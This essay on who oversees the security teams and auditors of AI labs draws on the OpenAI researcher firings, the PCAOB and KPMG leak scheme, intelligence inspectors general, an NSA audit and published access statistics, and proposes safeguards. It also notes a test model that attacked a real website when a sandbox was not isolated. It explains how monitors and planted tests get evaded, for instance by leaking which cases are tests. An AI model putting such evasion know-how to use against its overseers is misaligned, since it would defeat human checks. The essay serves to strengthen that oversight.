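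Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the company told her it fired her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had asked OpenAI almost a year earlier to remove her access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

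OpenAI said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also referred to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, but did not say what it was. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said that Wang's access to the email was not itself a problem. The three researchers and Greenblatt all deny leaking anything.

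The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A lab has to be able to investigate leaks, and self-deleting messages make this very hard. They also left the researchers without a record that might have cleared them. OpenAI's case rests on unpublished findings by its own security investigators, so outsiders are in the position of a board that reads only the security team's summary.

The effect on auditing doesn't depend much on who is right. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Korbak told the Journal former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties, and that Wang worried they would be too frightened to tell auditors "what's really going on". Both have an obvious interest in saying so, but one would also expect such fear after three people lost their jobs. Apollo's terms may add to the problem. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't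 approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so such an employee couldn't report the security team in confidence.

Korbak wants clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. A lab could provide one approved channel that keeps a permanent record the security team can't read, with a copy held outside the company. If the security team suspects someone of leaking to the auditor, it should pass the case to a board committee with its own lawyer, because the team may be the subject of the conversation. The auditor can protect her sources by interviewing randomly chosen employees as well as those who ask to see her. If she sees twenty random employees a month and one who asked, someone guessing from the list of 21 has about a 5 per cent chance of picking the one who asked.

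### Who audits these auditors

Several labs may hire the same auditor and share its mistakes. Irregular, a company that tests how well AI systems can hack, built a test environment for OpenAI that was supposed to be cut off from the internet but wasn't. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real website, which the model attacked. *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in SC Media, reports that Irregular later traced disclosures by more than one customer to the same fault in a single test scenario. It argues that every evaluation should leave a record of its set-up, so that an evaluator who finds a fault months later can tell which clients it affected.

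In 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor had approved misleading accounts, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect financial audit firms. Its inspectors review the working papers from some of a firm's past audits and report what the firm did badly. They inspect the largest firms every year. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies. Listed companies and brokers must pay a fee that funds the board, so audit firms cannot cut its budget. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI auditors, with standards that the government approves.

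Inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) depend on audit firms not knowing which audits the inspectors will pick. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, had been doing badly in these inspections. In 2015 it hired a PCAOB inspector, Brian Sweet, who brought confidential lists of planned inspections with him. Over the next two years Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB and wanted a job at KPMG, leaked more lists. Senior KPMG partners had staff go back over the chosen audits before the inspectors arrived.

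The scheme came to light in 2017, when a KPMG partner learned that one of her own audits was on the list and reported it. The firm dismissed those involved and later paid a $50 million penalty. A jury convicted Wada and a senior KPMG partner of fraud in 2019. An appeals court later ruled in another case that a regulator's confidential plans are not property under the fraud laws, which weakened the legal basis for charges like these.

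The PCAOB had what AI auditors lack, including legal powers, secure funding and agreed standards. Its weak point was an employee who knew the inspection plan and hoped to work for a firm he inspected. The waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues recommend would have delayed Sweet's move to KPMG and made a job there a more distant prospect for Wada. An AI regulator could also choose each firm's sample by rolling dice on the morning of the inspection, which would leave much less to leak. The scheme ended because a KPMG partner acted on conscience, so even this system needed something like Hurwicz's intervenors.

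The PCAOB in turn answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, which appoints its members and approves its budget. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC. Supporters of the change saw the board as costly duplication. The Senate's rules for budget bills kept the proposal out of the final law, but the board's chair left that July at the request of the SEC's new chairman. An auditor of auditors can evidently lose its independence through an ordinary change of government, even without corruption.

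### What an outside audit leaves trusted

After a good outside audit, the lab's board and the public no longer have to take the head of security's word for what his team does. Instead, they have to trust that the auditor is honest and skilled, that the logs she reads are complete, and that staff are willing to speak to her. Because AI has no equivalent of the PCAOB, they also have to trust the auditor's own managers to catch her mistakes.

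Outside auditors depend above all on the executives who signed the contract. A chief executive who dislikes an auditor's questions can interpret "intellectual property" broadly, approve fewer employees for interviews, or wait four months for the pilot to end. Publicity makes each of these moves more embarrassing, and a contract that requires the board's consent makes them slower. Someone with a legal right to demand the records, such as an inspector general, could stay without the chief executive's agreement.

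## How inspectors general and legislative committees oversee intelligence agencies

An inspector general audits and investigates a government agency from an office inside it, with a legal right to see its records. The United States relies on inspectors general and two committees of Congress to oversee its intelligence agencies. This arrangement dates from the 1970s and is one of the longest-running attempts to oversee people who conduct secret surveillance. Like a lab's security team, the agencies can read private messages, have good reasons to keep outsiders away, and can investigate anyone who complains about them.

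### The rules since the Church Committee

In 1975 and 1976, a Senate committee led by Frank Church found that the CIA had opened Americans' letters, the National Security Agency (NSA) had collected their telegrams, and the FBI had tried to discredit Martin Luther King. Until then, a few senior members of Congress had supervised the agencies informally. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. The CIA's director chose the agency's inspector general until 1989, when Congress responded to the Iran-Contra scandal by requiring the President to appoint the inspector general and the Senate to confirm the choice.

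The table gives the main rules for the CIA's inspector general in the U.S. Code, with the gap that each one leaves.

| Question | Rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| What can she see? | All records of the CIA's programs, and any employee or contractor she needs to question | She can't subpoena other government agencies |
| To whom does she report? | The Director, who must send her half-yearly reports to the two committees within 30 days | The Director reads them first and can add comments |
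| Who can dismiss her? | Only the President, who must give the committees 30 days' notice and detailed reasons | The reasons don't have to be good ones |
| Who can block an inquiry? | The Director, to protect "vital national security interests" | The Director decides what those are |
| Who pays for her office? | It has its own line in the budget, and she can tell Congress if the sum is too small | Congress can still cut it |
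| Who chooses her staff? | She does | The CIA's security officials still control clearances |

An inspector general with these powers could read the friendly analyst's closed alert and everything behind it, and the analyst could lose her job for refusing to explain it.

The CIA Director's power to block an inquiry is the largest concession to secrecy. The *Inspector General Act of 1978* forbade the heads of ordinary agencies to stop an audit or investigation. The CIA Director can stop one, but he must by law send the congressional committees his reasons within seven days, and the inspector general can send them her reply. A separate inspector general covers all the intelligence agencies. Under the U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, a high classification is not by itself a sufficient reason to deny this official access. A lab could adopt the same rule for projects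 that an executive calls too sensitive to audit.

The CIA's inspector general must go straight to the committees in some situations, including when an inquiry should focus on the Director or one of his senior deputies, when she can't resolve a dispute with the Director, and when she has tried everything else and still can't get important documents. The rule is sensible, but it takes effect only once someone at the top is under suspicion. It would not have removed Peter Williams from Trenchant's inquiry, because nobody there suspected him.

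The rules for employees are weaker. A CIA employee can take an urgent concern to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. If the inspector general decides it doesn't, the employee can contact the committees directly, but must first tell the Director through the inspector general, even if the Director is the person suspected. The employee must also follow the Director's instructions on how to contact the committees securely. The U.S. Code also lets NSA staff report urgent concerns to the inspector general of the Defense Department, to which the NSA belongs.

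### What the committees control

The committees' power comes from money and law. Each year they draft an act authorising the agencies' activities, and an agency can't spend money on anything Congress hasn't authorised. The Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the agencies, must send them classified explanations of each agency's budget within five days of the President's budget. The President must also tell them about covert operations, though in exceptional cases he can limit this to eight leaders of Congress.

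The senior member of the minority party on either committee can demand any of the CIA inspector general's reports, just as the chair can. This matters because the majority often belongs to the President's party and may prefer not to investigate. A lab could let any independent director demand an audit report without a board vote.

The committees know little beyond what the agencies tell them, and secrecy rules limit what members can do with that information. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least "not wittingly". Wyden knew from classified briefings that this was wrong, but the rules kept him from saying so. The public learned the truth three months later, when journalists published classified documents they had received from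 Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered NSA computers.

### An audit of the NSA's administrators

The NSA began 40 projects, together called Secure the Net, to prevent another such theft. In June 2015 it told both committees that it had completed 34 of them. Congress still ordered an audit in the classified annex to that year's intelligence act. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General reported the results in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016).

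The auditors chose seven projects they considered most important for controlling privileged access. Between January and July 2016, they visited the NSA's headquarters, its sites in Texas and Utah, and a laboratory at North Carolina State University.

| Project | Verdict | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| Sort administrators into tiers with different access | Done | A written policy defined each tier |
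| Count the administrators and remove access they didn't need | Done | The NSA had reviewed who needed it |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly done | Unlocked server racks at three of the four sites, and no guidance on managing keys |
| Require a two-stage sign-in for administrators | Partly done | Some high-risk users didn't have it |
| Use software to monitor privileged users | Not effective | It didn't cover all of them |
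| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effective | The number rose steadily after a recount |
| Reduce the number of people who may copy data to removable drives | Not effective | The number rose for a year after a recount |

The unlocked racks attracted the most attention, because a two-person rule does little if the equipment in the room is unlocked and the second person isn't watching. Arguably a worse failure was that the NSA did not know, before the leak, how many people had privileged access. Officials said they had kept the figure in a spreadsheet that they no longer had. Their list of people who could copy data to removable drives had become corrupted in the months before the leak. The agency told everyone who wanted this permission to reapply, received fewer applications than its earlier guess at the number of people who had it, and declared that it had reduced that number.

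The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General blamed the lack of a strategy that included a way to measure completion. In some cases, NSA staff documented their work on a project only after reporting it complete.

The NSA agreed with every recommendation, though the auditors found that its replies left out some specifics. It called its progress "a good news story" and asked the auditors to soften their statement that it had cared more about acting than about assessing risks, pointing out that it had been responding to an emergency. The auditors accepted that there had been an emergency but did not change the statement.

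The audit covered only seven of the 40 projects, and the auditors did not choose the sites at random, so the results can't be extended to the whole agency. But there was other evidence that the danger had not passed. Two days before the report's date, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, who had been taking secret material home for about twenty years.

This is probably the best public example of how an outside auditor can test a security team's claims. The committees had received a figure of 34 out of 40, but checking whether the racks had locks required people with a legal right of entry. Most of the method needs no special skill. An auditor at a lab could begin by asking how many people have privileged access today, how many had it a year ago, and what record supports each number.

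Outsiders had to wait for the audit's results. According to Motherboard, the finding about the racks first appeared in a House Intelligence Committee report in December 2016. Government Executive (2017) reported that a redacted version of the audit came out in June 2017, after a freedom of information request.

### Who investigates an inspector general

Complaints about an inspector general go to the Integrity Committee, part of a council to which all federal inspectors general belong. The U.S. Code's *Establishment of the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency* makes the council an independent body within the executive branch. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Inspectors General* (2023) lists the committee's six members as four inspectors general, an FBI representative and the head of the government's ethics office. The committee borrows investigators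 from another inspector general's office and can recommend a punishment but not impose one. It sends its findings to Congress and to whoever appointed the person under investigation.

The committee has had some effect. The inspector general of the federal housing finance agency resigned in 2021 after the committee confirmed that she and other senior leaders in her office had mistreated staff. In 2023 the committee found that the inspector general of the commodity futures regulator had wrongly revealed whistleblowers' identities, and the regulator suspended him.

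The Integrity Committee works slowly. Federal law allows about 217 days from a complaint to a final report, including 150 for the investigation. *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office, examined five investigations, which took between 427 and 1,246 days.

Over four and a half years, the committee received 16,245 complaints, opened 460 cases and completed 15 investigations, about one for every 1,100 complaints. A single program manager decided which complaints were frivolous. The committee's written standards required a lawyer to check those decisions, but the chair ended the checks in January 2021 without changing the standards. At the last committee in the chain, as on the friendly analyst's team, one person could therefore close a case without review.

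GAO did not show that the manager had dismissed any valid complaint. Anyone can email the committee, so many of the messages may have had nothing to do with inspectors general. The council accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations. GAO left its own inspector general out of the review to protect its independence, so this case didn't end the regress of overseers who need oversight either.

### When the CIA investigated its overseers

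In 2007 Michael Hayden, then Director of the CIA, ordered an inquiry into the work of the agency's inspector general, John Helgerson. Helgerson had written a highly critical report on the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects, and some officers complained that his investigations were slow and unfair. Hayden gave the inquiry to Robert Deitz, a lawyer on his staff.

The complaints may have had some merit, since people under investigation are entitled to fair treatment. But critics pointed out that a committee of inspectors general already existed to hear such complaints. In early 2008 Hayden, the CIA director, announced that Helgerson, the inspector general, had agreed to changes, including an ombudsman to hear complaints about his office and an officer to check the quality of its work. Helgerson kept his job. Hayden had no power to dismiss him, but he could still make criticizing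 the CIA more unpleasant for the next inspector general.

The second dispute grew out of the Senate committee's own study of the interrogation program. The committee's staff read millions of pages of CIA records in a building leased by the CIA, on computers it supplied. They found an internal CIA review that supported some of their criticisms and that the agency had not meant to give them. To find out how the staff had obtained the review, CIA officers searched the staff's part of the network in January 2014.

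Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, disclosed the search in March and said it might have violated the constitutional separation of powers. CIA Director John Brennan denied that the agency had hacked the Senate's computers. The CIA's acting general counsel had asked the Justice Department to consider whether the Senate staff had committed a crime. He had earlier been a lawyer in the unit that ran the interrogation program, and Feinstein said the committee's study named him more than 1,600 times.

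In July the CIA's inspector general, David Buckley, concluded that five employees had improperly gained access to the Senate's files, and that the accusation against the Senate staff rested on inaccurate information. Brennan apologised, then appointed a board of three CIA officers and two outsiders, chaired by the former senator Evan Bayh. In January 2015 the board disputed parts of Buckley's report and recommended that nobody face discipline, because the CIA and the Senate had never clearly agreed who could search the network. The Justice Department declined to investigate either side.

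Buckley left the CIA that month, for reasons the agency said were unrelated. The CIA did not have another Senate-confirmed inspector general until 2021. A President can weaken oversight by delaying the nomination of an inspector general.

The committee still published a long summary of its study in December 2014, so the search did not stop its work. But the Bayh board had a point about the missing agreement. An auditor at an AI lab should have a written contract that states who may search her files and computer, for what reasons, and who outside the security team must approve a search.

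### The dismissals of 2025

On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including Robert Storch of the Defense Department, whose office had audited the NSA in 2016. The inspectors general learned of this from a two-sentence email that mentioned "changing priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Their agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings.

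In 2020 Trump removed two inspectors general and told Congress only that he had lost confidence in them, according to The Washington Times (2025). Congress tightened the rules on dismissal in 2022, requiring detailed reasons specific to each case. When Trump dismissed inspectors general in 2025, he gave neither those reasons nor the required 30 days' notice.

Eight of the dismissed officials sued. Government lawyers argued that the President could remove an inspector general without showing cause and without waiting 30 days after notifying Congress, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*.

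Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes wrote that it was "obvious" that Trump had broken the law by firing inspectors general, but refused to reinstate them. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her reasoning that losing 30 days in office "is not irreparable harm". Even if she had reinstated them, the President could have given notice and dismissed them a month later.

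The ruling is understandable if the notice period exists to benefit the inspector general, but less convincing if it exists for Congress. In 30 days, an inspector general could brief the committees, complete a nearly finished report and make sure nobody discarded her evidence, but she could do none of this if the agency cut off her account on the first day.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism surveillance, had even less protection. Three days after the email, Trump removed three of its four serving members, leaving it without the quorum it needed for most of its work. Members served fixed six-year terms, but the law did not expressly limit the President's power to remove them. A judge ruled in May 2025 that two of the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court suspended his order in July.

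In 2020, Attorney General William Barr created the FBI's Office of Internal Auditing by memo to check that agents followed the rules on national-security surveillance. The FBI closed the office in 2025 and moved its work to the Inspection Division. It could do this without asking Congress because only a memo had established the office. Most oversight bodies inside AI labs have no better protection against closure.

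### Whether the President must be able to dismiss them

The executive's case for removing inspectors general at will begins with Article II of the Constitution, which gives the President the executive power and makes him responsible for seeing that the laws are faithfully executed. An inspector general uses some of that power when she issues a subpoena or refers a suspect for prosecution. If the President can't remove her, no elected official controls what she does. Soskin (2025), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin*, argues that removal at will is overwhelmingly the default rule and that inspectors general don't fit the narrow exceptions to it. Soskin was himself the Transportation Department's inspector general, so the argument doesn't come only from people whom inspectors general investigate.

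A group of senators took the opposite side in a brief that Senator Cantwell's office published. They argue that an inspector general helps ensure that officials faithfully execute the laws Congress has passed, and that nothing in Article II stops Congress from requiring notice before the President removes one. The President can still dismiss an inspector general, but he has to wait a month and give his reasons.

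Because a notice rule leaves the final decision with the President, the two sides disagree mainly about whether Congress can make that decision slower and more visible. The executive has a strong argument against making an inspector general impossible to remove, since she would then be another overseer without oversight, but its argument against a 30-day delay seems weaker.

Recent rulings have mostly favoured the President. The Supreme Court held in Trump v. Slaughter (2026) that he can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, according to Townhall's *Federal Court Block Trump Administration DEI Firings* (2026). Judge Reyes had left the constitutional question open until that decision, and the Clearinghouse still listed her case as ongoing in July. An appeals court was considering removals from two more government boards in November, according to Birle's *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s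 takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (2026).

A week earlier, the same court had upheld a limit on dismissals. RedState's *You're Fired! Not So Fast, Says DC Circuit* (2026) reports that the administration could not remove the director of Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster, without an advisory board's approval. The judges reasoned that the President keeps ultimate control because he can replace the board. He had already dismissed six of its seven members without replacing them, so he could not easily get its approval.

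Congress might be able to protect some inspectors general in the same way, but the ruling concerned a lower-ranking official and may not extend to people the President appoints directly.

### Britain's judicial commissioners

Britain does more of its oversight before surveillance begins. Since the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister's warrant for the most intrusive surveillance normally takes effect only after a judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, has approved it. In urgent cases the commissioner reviews it within three working days. Commissioners serve renewable three-year terms. Except in a few cases, such as imprisonment or bankruptcy, the Prime Minister can remove a commissioner only if both Houses of Parliament agree.

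Advance approval suits a lab's most dangerous actions, such as copying model weights or turning off a log, because reporting them afterward can't undo them. But commissioners can judge only what an agency shows them. In 2019 Adrian Fulford, the first head of the commissioners, found that the security service MI5 had been handling intercepted data unlawfully and that its assurances to the commissioners were wrong.

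### What a lab could copy without a law

A lab could create a similar post by contract for a reviewer who checks the security team and reports to the board. The table lists the protections the lab could adopt.

| Protection | A version for a lab | How an executive could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | One term of five years, with no renewal | Abolish the post |
| Notice of removal | 30 days' notice, with written reasons to the board and an outside body | Lock her out on the first day |
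| Own budget | The board sets it two years ahead, and she can object to the outside body | Plead a financial emergency |
| Second reporting line | She reports directly to the outside body when an executive is under suspicion | Choose an outside body that never acts |
| Automatic successor | Her deputy takes over until the board appoints someone | Transfer the deputy first |

A lab that gave its overseer a fixed term would improve on the American model, because the CIA's inspector general has none. An automatic successor would follow a change Congress made in 2022, under which the deputy normally fills in if an inspector general dies or resigns. The President can choose someone else only from among experienced staff of inspectors general's offices, and must give the congressional committees 30 days' notice.

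The 2025 dismissals show that a notice requirement does little if ignoring it has no consequences. Compensation alone is a weak deterrent. For a reviewer earning $400,000 a year with four years left, full compensation would cost $1.6 million, a small sum for a large lab. A better contract would keep her access open during the notice period and require an outside trustee to send her unfinished reports to every independent director as soon as her account closed. These protections would take effect without waiting for a court.

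Some oversight powers have to come from a law. A company's reviewer can threaten current staff with dismissal, but she can't compel a former employee, a cloud provider or a foreign buyer to produce documents, and she can't make it a crime to lie to her. If she takes a trade secret to a regulator, her contract can promise that the lab won't sue her, but only a statute can protect her if the lab breaks that promise or if she holds other companies' secrets. A law can also stop a founder who controls the board from rewriting the rules, as long as the government enforces it.

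### The people at the top of the chain

The American system still depends on the honesty of inspectors general and on which records agencies let them see. It depends even more on the President, who appoints them, can dismiss them and can leave their posts empty. The dismissals of inspectors general in 2025 broke the law, but the court that confirmed this eight months later did not reverse them.

The committees could have responded to the dismissals by withholding money or refusing to confirm replacements. Two senior senators, one from each party, wrote to ask for the missing reasons, but Congress did not use its stronger powers to reverse the dismissals. A lab's independent directors would face a similar choice if the chief executive locked out the reviewer. A clause in the reviewer's contract would give them grounds to object, but some would have to be willing to oppose the chief executive,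 who may have put them on the board.

The committees answer to voters, who are the final guardians in Hurwicz's account. Voters can't punish a committee for ignoring a report they aren't allowed to read, so this check depends on how much the agencies and their overseers make public.

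## Publishing how privileged access was used

If a lab publishes figures on how its overseers used their access, voters, customers, insurers and former staff can all examine them. The chain of oversight then doesn't need to end with a specific, paid overseer. A dishonest executive can dismiss an inspector or wear down an auditor, but can't do that to everyone who might read the figures.

Suppose 1,000 people read a lab's quarterly figures, and each has a 1 in 200 chance of noticing a particular oddity. If they read independently, the chance that at least one notices is over 99 per cent. But no number of readers can find misconduct in the figures if it leaves no trace in them. A large readership also helps little if everyone assumes that someone else has checked.

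### Bentham's open prison

In *Panopticon, or, the Inspection-House*, the English philosopher Bentham proposed a round prison with cells along the outer wall and an inspector in the middle whom the prisoners couldn't see. They would behave because he might always be watching. Bentham described the plan in letters from Russia in 1786 and 1787, and people now remember it mainly as a picture of total surveillance.

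Bentham worried about the inspector too. In the sixth letter, he claims that the building solves Juvenal's problem of who guards the guards. The head inspector could watch his subordinates as easily as they watched the prisoners, and the public could watch him, because the doors would stand open to "the great open committee of the tribunal of the world". Visitors could see the whole prison from one spot, and Bentham expected this to please judges, who found ordinary prison visits disgusting. In the ninth letter, he also proposes making the manager publish his accounts on oath, with a penalty if he didn't.

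Bentham's visitors needed no training to recognise a starving prisoner, and they saw the prison itself instead of the manager's description. The judges among them could also act on what they saw. Readers of a lab's published figures start with none of these advantages. The lab has to define the figures plainly enough for an outsider to understand. Someone outside the security team has to be able to check them against the logs, and someone with power over the lab, such as a regulator, an insurer or an independent director, has to be willing to act on them.

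### What a lab could publish

Most of the useful figures are totals, which reveal little about individual people or defences.

| What to publish | What a reader can learn | How to limit the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Break-glass uses, and how many people made them | Whether emergencies have become routine | Don't name the systems |
| Share reviewed within a deadline | Whether anyone looks afterwards | Give the share for the whole lab, not for each team |
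| Overdue reviews, and the age of the oldest | Whether an average hides a backlog | Publish a quarter late |
| Disciplinary outcomes by rank | Whether senior staff get off lightly | Combine four quarters, and wait until appeals are over |
| Changes to the monitoring rules | Whether the lab is watching less | Count the changes without describing them |
| Hashes of the underlying records | Nothing at first | Add random data before hashing |

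A published hash lets others check whether the lab has since changed its records. Suppose the lab reports 22 break-glass uses and publishes a hash of the full list, which includes the time and outcome of each review. If a court asks for the list two years later, the lab has to produce one that matches the hash, so it can't add reviews that never happened. The hash doesn't prove that the original list was accurate.

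The lab should publish the root hashes of its logs less often than it sends them to witnesses. A root normally comes with the number of entries in the log, and a thief who saw that number jump overnight might guess that an investigation had begun. The lab could avoid this by publishing one root a day, each a month late. The witnesses would already have these roots, so they could confirm that the lab hadn't replaced any during the delay.

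### A sample report, read by a sceptic

All the figures in this table are invented.

| Measure | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with privileged access (managers among them) | 240 (48) | 245 (49) | 250 (50) |
| Break-glass uses | 48 | 51 | 22 |
| Reviewed within five working days | 44 | 46 | 22 |
| Reviewed late | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Unreviewed at the end of the quarter | 1 | 3 | 0 |
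| New standing permissions to skip approval | 4 | 5 | 31 |
| Monitoring rules narrowed or turned off | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| Alerts closed by the insider-risk team | 3,900 | 3,950 | 3,120 |
| Closed alerts rechecked by the review team | 195 | 198 | 156 |
| Closures the review team overturned | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Planted tests the review team caught | 14 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| People disciplined (managers among them) | 5 (0) | 4 (0) | 6 (0) |

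A sceptic would worry more about the third-quarter column than the other two, even though a press officer could truthfully say that in that quarter the lab reviewed every emergency access on time, caught every planted test and had 21 per cent fewer alerts.

Break-glass uses fell by 29, but the lab granted 31 new standing permissions, which let the holder skip approval at any time. Engineers may be taking the same actions as before under these permissions, in which case nobody reviews most of those actions. The three uses that nobody had reviewed by the end of the second quarter also no longer appear in the table. The lab should carry an overdue review forward until someone completes it.

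The review team caught 27 of the first 40 planted tests, then all of the next 20. At its earlier rate, the chance of catching all 20 was about 1 in 2,600. Better training could explain the improvement, but a better team should also have found more wrongly closed alerts. It overturned none, though at its earlier rate it would have overturned about four, so somebody may have told the team which cases were tests.

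Alerts fell in the same quarter as 14 cuts to the monitoring rules. Perhaps the cuts removed only false alarms. A reader would want to know who approved them, and whether copying 40 gigabytes to a laptop would still set off an alert.

Managers make up a fifth of the people with privileged access, but none of the 15 people disciplined was a manager. If managers were as likely as anyone else to be disciplined, this would happen about 3.5 per cent of the time. Managers may do less hands-on work and so have fewer chances to break the rules, or they may resign quietly before a case ends.

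Each oddity could have an innocent explanation, and readers can't tell from the table whether it does. But a director or a journalist can use the table to decide what to ask for next.

### Counts from the intelligence agencies

American intelligence agencies have published surveillance figures since June 2014. The thirteenth edition is the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Much of it concerns Section 702, a law that lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The collection includes some messages Americans sent to those foreigners, and the agencies report how often they searched it for information about Americans.

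The report explains at length what counts as a search, because the rules vary. For searches of message contents, the NSA counts each approved email address once, however often its staff use it. For searches of only data about messages, such as who contacted whom, it counts every search. The FBI counts each search term once, but if a batch of 50 searches includes one American, it counts all 50. A lab could cause similar confusion by counting emergency accounts in one quarter and uses of them in the next.

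The FBI's reported searches on Americans have fallen sharply since 2021. The Record's *New data shows increase FBI searches on Americans* gives 2,964,643 searches for 2021, 119,383 for 2022 and 57,094 for 2023. ODNI reports 5,518 for the following year and 7,413 for the year to November 2025. It calls the latest rise slight, though it is 34 per cent. It also says the counting method does not change, but explains elsewhere that the FBI changed its method for the 2022 figures. That isn't evidence of bad faith, but readers should calculate the changes themselves rather than rely on ODNI's descriptions.

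Explaining a count can matter as much as publishing it, because readers might otherwise take an increase as a sign of wrongdoing. When an agency asks who an unnamed American in an NSA report is, the NSA may reveal the name. It revealed 24,487 such identities in 2025, almost twice as many as in 2024. ODNI attributes the increase to a single report on foreign attempts to hack critical infrastructure.

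An outsider can check whether the figures are consistent with each other, but not whether any of the totals are correct. For 2024, the summary lists 113 FBI searches made to meet legal duties to hand over evidence, but 114 such searches in which staff opened the results. The agencies presumably counted the two differently. Justice Department lawyers review every American search term that the NSA approves for message contents, and ODNI reviews a sample, so the public relies on the government's own reviewers.

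Totals also don't show which searches were improper, because every search adds one to the count. The Record reports that the FBI improperly searched the collection for people charged over the 2021 attack on the Capitol, people involved in the 2020 George Floyd protests and a member of the House Intelligence Committee.

### Showing customers who touched their data

Cloud companies can give customers access records that they can check. Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Transparency* describes logs that show customers what Google's staff did with their data, so customers can confirm that staff had a valid reason, such as fixing an outage or answering a support request. If an entry cites a support request, the customer knows whether she made one. Google Cloud's *Access Transparency documentation* also describes a related service that lets customers approve or refuse access in advance.

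A customer can't review access that Google doesn't log. Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists several kinds of access that produce no log entry, including access that the law forbids Google to disclose and queries that don't target customer data, such as one for the average size of records across many customers. The exclusions seem reasonable, but the customer has to trust Google to apply them correctly.

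A lab could do the same for its staff by telling each employee when someone on the security team read their messages and what kind of case justified it. An analyst who read a colleague's messages out of curiosity would then risk a complaint from the one person who knows there was no case. The lab would have to delay notices during investigations, and should publish how many it is delaying and for how long. Notices wouldn't expose the analyst who closed the alert about her friend, since the friend would be unlikely to complain.

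### Apple's public list of software

Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs AI requests from customers' devices on Apple's servers. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's description of the system, notes that when a cloud AI service promises not to log certain data, researchers generally cannot verify the promise. Apple addresses this by making the software public and leaving out the remote access that administrators normally use. If this works, there is no break-glass access to report.

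Apple lists every release of its Private Cloud Compute software in a public tamper-evident log, and customers' devices won't send data to a server unless it can prove cryptographically that it is running listed software. The software developer Willison (2024) considered this the most impressive part of the design. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* says researchers can check that the log is consistent, download the releases and run them on their own Macs.

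A skilled outsider can therefore find out what the listed software does, which is much more than ODNI's readers or Google's customers can do. She still has to trust that Apple's chips identify the software accurately and that the device, also made by Apple, refuses unlisted servers. The method also suits a narrow service better than a whole company, because a lab can't run without administrators. But a lab could publish the software that collects its logs and set its servers to send logs only to a store running that software. An engineer could then no longer quietly install a version that skips certain entries.

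### Accurate figures and the Snowden disclosures

Before 2013 the American government published some surveillance figures. The Justice Department reported making 212 applications for business records in 2012 under its foreign-intelligence powers. A reader could easily have assumed these were 212 separate investigations of a few people each.

The first of Edward Snowden's documents to appear in the press, in June 2013, was an order requiring part of the phone company Verizon to hand over records of all its customers' calls every day for three months. Nobody has shown that the figure of 212 was wrong, but a single application could cover millions of people. ODNI now publishes both numbers, reporting three Section 702 orders and an estimated 349,823 targets for 2025. A lab should likewise publish how many permissions it granted and how much each one covers.

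Published figures could not have corrected the Director of National Intelligence's false answer to Senator Wyden either, because everyone who could check the figures against actual practice was bound to secrecy.

Snowden took far more than he needed to correct the record. Officials say this damaged operations against foreign targets. His defenders reply that complaining internally would have been useless because the complaint would have gone to officials who had approved the programme. Both claims could be true. He also worked for a contractor, and the protections for intelligence employees at the time mostly didn't cover contractors. A safe way to report that a particular figure is false would give an insider less reason to copy an archive.

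### Whistleblower law for AI company staff

The people who compile a lab's figures are the most likely to know when the figures are misleading. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. Insiders apparently knew about the weakness well before the public did.

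*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives an example of how expensive speaking up can be. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law had offered him little protection.

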